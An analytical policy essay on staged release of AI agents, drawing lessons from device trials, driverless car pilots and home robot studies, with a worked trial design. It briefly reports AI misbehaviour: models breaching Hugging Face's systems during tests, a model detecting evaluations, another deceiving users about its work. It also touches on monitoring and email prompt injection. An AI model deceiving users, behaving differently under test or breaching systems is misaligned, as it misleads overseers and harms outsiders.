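Regulators can also order companies to delete models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In a home trial, asking for separate consent before training on anyone's recordings is much easier than deleting a model later. China's rules require such consent for training on sensitive personal data from conversations, unless another law provides otherwise.

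### Who should pay for continued access

Sponsors argue that a duty of open-ended support would deter them from running trials. An early prototype may need an engineer to keep it working, and may be less safe than the model that replaces it. A university laboratory whose grant is ending can't promise repairs for ten years. One implant developer quoted in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* called the lack of access after a first trial in humans a grey area, because participants hear many times that they may not benefit and still agree to take part.

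Participants reply that they took the risk when nobody knew whether the device worked, and that the sponsor keeps what it learned from them. The bioethicist Joseph Fins has proposed a principle of "non-abandonment", under which researchers and sponsors who implant a device owe the participant continuing care and must pay for it (Hansson 2021, *The ethics of explantation*). But most sponsors of brain implant trials don't pay for removal or for a rechargeable battery, according to an article Hansson cites.

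Participants' consent doesn't seem to fully justify withdrawing a device, because they can't know beforehand how much it will change their lives. The argument that requiring continued support would deter trials is plausible but hard to test, since nobody counts the trials that never started. It is also much stronger against lifelong support than against support for a fixed period. If supporting one robot costs $2,500 a year, two more years in 20 homes would cost $100,000, a sixth of the price of 20 robots at $30,000 each. A sponsor with enough money for the trial could probably pay for this too.

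Home robots also differ from implants because removing one requires no surgery and a person can often take over its work. Someone whose robot chats or fetches the post may need only advance notice and a chance to say goodbye. But if a paralysed man can eat without a carer only because of a robotic arm, and no product on sale would replace it, the case for letting him keep it is nearly as strong as the case for letting Leggett keep her implant.

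A promise of support is worth little if the sponsor goes bankrupt, so the money has to be out of its creditors' reach. Before the trial, the sponsor can buy a bond that pays for support if the company fails. Mining companies commonly provide similar guarantees for cleaning up their sites. Insurance is another option. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues recommend that the insurance already required for EU device trials explicitly cover losses from a manufacturer's bankruptcy, though they say that dedicated schemes need further study. Insurers may charge a young company a lot for this, but the ethics board would learn something about the company's finances from the price.

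Repairing a robot takes technical knowledge as well as money. *What Happens When Robots Die?* proposes that makers disclose from the start what depends on their servers, and use escrow, in which an independent party holds materials such as software and releases them if the company closes. For a home trial, these materials should include repair instructions, a parts list and the keys needed to install updates. Publishing everything openly would let more people help, but could expose security flaws that nobody is left to fix. Either way, before the first household gets a robot, someone outside the company should try to repair one and run it without the company's servers, using only those materials.

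## What the three kinds of trial offer for advanced AI

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that acts for its user by sending emails, filling in forms or paying for things. Companies are now releasing general-purpose agents to millions of people, some of them old or disabled. Medical device trials, driverless car pilots and assistive robot studies each offer methods for releasing these agents in stages.

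| | Medical device trials | Driverless car pilots | Assistive robot studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of review | Ethics board, plus a regulator for riskier devices and sometimes a data monitoring committee | Public authority issues permits, relying largely on the company's own safety case | Ethics board, and rarely anyone else |
| Consent | Each participant or a representative | Passengers choose to ride, but pedestrians have no say | Each participant, sometimes with the household |
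| Exposure data | Modest, but often with a comparison group | Millions of miles, with human crash records for comparison | A few homes, usually with no comparison group |
| Power to halt | Sponsor, ethics board or regulator | Regulator can suspend a permit or close one type of road | Research team or ethics board |
| Treatment of updates | Significant changes need approval | Frequent updates, with approval for certain listed changes | Team changes the robot as it goes |
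| Duties afterwards | Follow-up, but seldom a right to keep the device | Continued crash reporting, with little owed to riders | Often none beyond collecting the robot |

Device trials are strongest on review and consent, while driverless car pilots are strongest on exposure data and the power to halt. Robot studies rank last on most rows, but they have shown most clearly how a system and a household interfere with each other.

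### An agent has no fixed task

Device regulators start from a product's intended purpose, but an agent may not have a specific one. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots, the company's personal agents, noticing a higher internet bill, requesting a refund on a television and rearranging volunteers' shifts. Even if an agent handled ten thousand refunds correctly, that would be almost no evidence of how it would handle a prescription.

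Operating limits still work if they restrict what the agent is able to do, whatever the task. In the instructions for its agent, xAI recommends explicit boundaries for making purchases, sending messages, deleting data, changing permissions and accepting legal terms. A $50 limit on each payment, for example, caps the loss from any one payment at $50, whether the agent is buying shoes or paying a gas bill.

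Enforcing such limits outside the model is safer. In 2025, The Mobile Indian reported that payment tokens for OpenAI's Instant Checkout worked only for amounts and merchants that the user had authorised. A payment system that rejects everything else is much easier to test than a model's judgement, just as the maximum dose was easier to test in the bionic pancreas. But spending limits wouldn't stop an agent that can only read and send email from telling a neighbour about someone's diagnosis.

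### One update can fail everywhere at once

Suppose two agents each have 10 million users. With the first, each user independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a serious payment error, so about 100 people are harmed each year. With the second, there is a 1% chance each year that a bad update harms 10,000 people on the same night. The average is also 100 people a year, but banks and helplines could deal with 100 separate errors much more easily than with 10,000 overnight.

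The second agent would also have a spotless record in 99 years out of 100. Adding users doesn't help much here, because the number of updates matters more than the number of hours. By the same reasoning as in the stopping calculations for home trials, a company that has sent out 20 updates without a disaster can be 95% confident only that the rate of disastrous updates is below about one in seven, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. This assumes that the updates are similar enough to count together.

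A partial release helps more with agents than with robots. Suppose an update harms one user in 10,000 within a week. If a company sends it to 30,000 people first, about three will be harmed on average, and there is a 95% chance of at least one case. Sending it to 10 million people at once would harm about 1,000. No home robot study could find such a rare fault in a week, but an agent company can do so fairly cheaply if somebody notices the harm and reports it.

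However, adding users doesn't make slow harms appear sooner. A man may take a year to lose the habit of reading his own bank statements, and a week-long trial with a million users won't reveal that. Companies should therefore keep some early users in a long follow-up study while they release the agent more widely.

### Harm to people outside the trial

Laboratory tests of a robot put few outsiders at risk, so they are a natural first stage, but laboratory tests of AI agents can endanger outsiders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and the controls meant to isolate the models failed. Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part.

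Individual consent can't solve this, because an agent may deal with anyone who has an email address. Driverless car pilots are a better model, because public authorities decide on behalf of pedestrians and companies must report crashes no matter who is hurt. A similar rule for agents could require companies to report every known case in which an agent entered a system without permission or paid the wrong person. It could also require them to report how many actions their agents took, so that outsiders could calculate a rate.

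Outsiders should also be able to refuse to deal with AI agents. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reported that some retailers and service providers ban agents from their platforms. A company that respects these bans will lose some sales, but an agent that pretends to be a human customer takes away the retailer's choice.

### When a model recognises a test

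A language model, unlike an insulin pump, may behave differently when it is being studied. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

Car regulators have faced a simpler version of this problem. In 2015, American officials accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Engineers wrote that deception into the software, whereas a language model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. The EU now tests emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory.

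For agents, the equivalent is to collect evidence during ordinary use, with checks that look like everyday work. This makes the later stages of a release more informative than the earlier ones, and it makes any gate that depends on a long run of correct answers in a test environment less reliable. A team should also avoid telling the agent, for example in its written instructions, that it is in a trial. Even then, an agent that behaves well under close monitoring may not continue to do so once the monitoring stops, so the team should keep some random checks permanently.

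### How AI companies stage releases now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one to the next. Models train without an internet connection, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

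Staff use has already been valuable. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that could work alone for very long periods. A limited number of staff used it and saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Engineers then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access.

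That is close to how a good home trial handles a near miss. But OpenAI published no count of incidents or hours of use, and acknowledged that a replay might not reproduce the bad actions. Its staff also resemble the fit participants in an early insulin trial. An engineer who sees an agent doing something strange will probably understand it and know how to stop it, while a retired bus driver may not.

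OpenAI mostly reviews itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A trial's data monitoring committee also only advises, but its members have no stake in the product. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the nonprofit meant to control OpenAI shows signs of overseeing it less closely than the company had agreed, though the group says much of the relevant information isn't public.

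OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, is a step towards independent review. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are to evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring, with protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The value of these assessments will depend on whether the organisations can see the original records and publish a finding that would delay a profitable release.

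*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) called this a delay. The day after the decision, OpenAI launched Dots on the older GPT-6 Astra, much as a trial team might keep an earlier version whose behaviour it knows.

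#### Claude Mythos

Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to protect people who would never use it, fearing that attackers would use the model to break into their computers. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others got early access so that they could test their own products.

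Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The unofficial site mythos.one reports that Fable 5 passes high-risk queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while trusted partners can use Mythos 5 without some of those safeguards. Anthropic had therefore moved from restricting access to the model to restricting what most people could use it for.

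This was a real staged release, and the first stage had a clear purpose, but it seems to have lacked a measurable condition for moving to the next stage. The company's stated goal, which the AI vendor WaveSpeed quotes, was for users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". A measurable condition might have been that software makers fix 90% of the most serious flaws, or that the new safeguards stay below a set failure rate in tests by outsiders.

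#### Dots and Muse

Dots also took nine weeks to reach a much wider public. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that they were first released in September to subscribers aged 18 or over on certain expensive plans, but not in most of Europe. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to its cheaper Plus plan and to Europe. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said the launch was limited because Dots needed a lot of computing power and because a small start would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used them. OpenAI credited the expansion to greater efficiency.

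It makes sense to start with a small group in order to learn from it, but efficiency is not evidence of safety. If OpenAI had a safety criterion for the expansion, such as a maximum rate of wrong payments, publishing it would let outsiders judge whether Dots had met it.

The company has been more specific about individual actions. Users decide what Dots may do alone, and a separate check runs before Dots act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment tool that hides card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The tool became available to American Pro subscribers on 13 November and to Plus subscribers 19 days later. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, Steele reported, so the company will eventually have to decide when an agent can pay without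 asking.

Muse, Meta's competing agent, spread faster. In October, CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reported that, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. At that speed, a harm that takes two months to appear would emerge only after millions had started using Muse. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, so a strict spending limit that protected a confused user would also cost Meta money.

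Protection for vulnerable users has concentrated on the young. Dots had a minimum age of 18 at launch, and the contents of OpenAI's June policy agenda (2026) include youth safety but have no heading for older or disabled adults. This may be partly because a company can set an age limit far more easily than it can tell whether a user has dementia. But it can give every user the option of a low spending limit, a trusted contact and a simple mode with fewer powers, without requiring a diagnosis or other proof that they are vulnerable.

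### Approval, gradual release or rules by sector

American and European law already requires some developers to assess their most capable models and disclose how they manage the risks, but it generally does not require government approval before release. The main disagreement is over whether it should, which depends largely on whether testing before release can reveal enough.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI companies should have to show that their products are safe before selling them, as drug companies do. In December 2025, he complained that American AI companies were less regulated than restaurants. The best argument for his position is scale. If an agent can gain 10 million users in six weeks, a regulator that acts only after harm appears will often be too late. Requiring approval also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has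 the data and the money to produce evidence.

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this idea in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*. They warned that a simple version would fit badly because the product is hard to define, its possible harms are not all known, and risks can spread beyond the company and its customers. Approving one version of a model also gives little assurance about the next, and tests before release are less convincing if the model can recognise them. Change control plans, which cover updates a maker can describe in advance, would help only partly, since the developer of a general-purpose model often learns what it can do after training it.

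These seem good reasons not to license each version of a model as if it were a drug. A regulator could instead license the company's release process, including the size of the first group, the harms it counts and the conditions for returning to an earlier version. This would be closer to how California permits driverless cars, where a company can release most updates without new approval but can lose its permit.

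OpenAI is the best-known advocate of gradual release. It argued in July that test conditions never perfectly match real use, and that limited use lets a company find and fix problems before more people have access. The episode with the long-running model supports this. Critics usually reply that a company with competitors will widen access too soon, and that its users become research subjects before anyone outside the company has read the plan. The company could also draw the wrong conclusions from user complaints, because people complain about an agent that refuses to book a flight but may never notice one that has paid a bill twice.

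Every home trial is a gradual release, so this reply is an objection to who decides when a trial can move to the next stage. OpenAI has moved some way towards the other side. Its policy paper on cyber defence called for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment, and for rules that tighten as capabilities grow. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further on training, arguing that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it is working towards full safety cases, whereas California already requires one for driverless cars. A public body that can test a model but can't delay it would have less power than the state's motor vehicle department.

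Others prefer to regulate AI by sector. The British government proposed in 2023 that existing regulators apply common principles to AI in their own fields. In a related argument, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because safety rules already apply there. They point to driverless cars, where companies with poor safety records lost out to a more careful one. Sector regulators also know things that a new AI agency would have to learn. A pharmacy regulator, for example, understands why a missed blood thinner is worse than a missed vitamin.

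However, a general-purpose agent can make choices that no sector's regulator covers. Suppose a woman's account runs low and her agent pays the electricity bill first, which leaves too little for her heart tablets. The payment was correct, so a financial regulator has no complaint, and the pharmacy never received an order. Somebody has to be responsible for the agent's choice between the bill and the tablets.

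The most workable arrangement is probably for sector regulators to set the conditions under which any agent may move money or order medicine, and for one independent body to review how each large company widens access and releases updates. Stronger review would start when an agent can do something that affects many people and is hard to undo, whatever its maker calls it. This would slow some releases. Ortiz said Dots reached Europe about two months later because regulatory approvals took extra time. That delay seems tolerable for help with household bills, particularly as people elsewhere had found some of the faults by then, but it would be harder to defend for an agent that gave a blind man control of his own correspondence.

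### An agent that orders medicine and pays bills

Suppose a woman of 82 lives alone, has the capacity to make decisions about her money, and struggles to read small print. She wants an agent to reorder her medication and pay her bills, about ten transactions a month in total. A trial could give the agent more freedom in four stages, with her agreement at each one. The figures are invented.

| Stage | Spending | Confirmation | Recipients | Condition for moving on |
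|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts only | None | She makes every payment and order herself | None | Two months in which every draft matches the bill or prescription |
| 2. Ask every time | $150 a payment, $500 a month | Every payment and order | Her pharmacy and companies she already pays | Three months with no wrong payment or late medicine, and she rejects five planted errors |
| 3. Ask about exceptions | As before | Bills more than 10% above normal, and any change to a medicine | As before | Six months without a serious error in any trial home |
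| 4. Add recipients | As before | As in stage 3, plus every new recipient | New ones allowed after a two-day wait | No further stage, but a review every three months |

After the first gate, each step relaxes only one limit. The two-day wait in stage 4 is mainly a guard against fraud. A criminal can send a convincing invoice, or hide instructions in an email that the agent then follows, and the delay gives the user or her bank time to notice.

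Her own record can't show that the agent is safe. Three months at ten transactions a month is 30 transactions, and 30 without an error rule out only an error rate above about 10%. If 100 homes have the same clean record, the trial can rule out more than about one error per home every eight years. At that rate, an agent in 10 million homes would still make about 100,000 errors a month. The evidence therefore has to come from all the homes together, and from many more homes before a wide release.

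The stages can test in her own home whether she works as a safeguard. With her prior agreement, the team sends five false requests during stage 2, such as a second copy of last month's water bill, and blocks the payment if she approves one. Someone who approves half of all wrong requests would pass three such tests one time in eight, but five only about one time in 32. If she approves a false request, the team has learned that asking her isn't enough, not that she has failed as a participant. It could have her bank or a person she trusts check unusual payments instead.

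A fingerprint or face scan can't replace this test, because it confirms who she is but not whether she understood the request. She also shouldn't be able to skip a stage by accident. When xAI's agent asks a user to approve an action, the user can choose "Always allow", which can save a rule for similar actions. In this trial, choosing it once could move her from stage 2 to stage 3, so the team should turn the option off until she has passed the gate.

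A spending limit doesn't protect her from mistakes with medicine. A $4 box of the wrong tablets could kill her, and so could an order that the agent never places. The agent should reorder only what is on her current prescription, and a pharmacist should check any change. The limit could itself harm her if the price of her inhaler rises above $150 and the payment system rejects the order.

Another risk is that the user doesn't answer a request for approval. xAI's approval requests expire after about ten minutes when the agent started the work without the user. This sensibly helps prevent people from approving old requests they no longer remember, but a woman who is napping will miss the request. If she hasn't answered by the time she has ten days of tablets left, the agent should alert the pharmacy or a relative. Keeping two weeks of spare medicine at home would prevent most missed orders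 from leaving her without tablets.

The relative's powers should also be restricted, because family members commit much of the financial abuse of older people. Her son could receive alerts and stop payments, but not raise the limits, approve new recipients or receive money from the agent himself.

An update can make much of this evidence out of date for every home at once. Suppose a new version treats her two blood pressure tablets as duplicates and stops ordering one. It would probably make the same mistake in every home with a similar prescription. The team should send each update to five homes first and check their next medicine orders by hand. If the update affects payments or medicines, the team should also return all the homes to stage 2 for a fortnight. If the agent's maker closes the service, she will need a large-print list of her bills, due dates and prescriptions, and somebody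 who has agreed to go through it with her.
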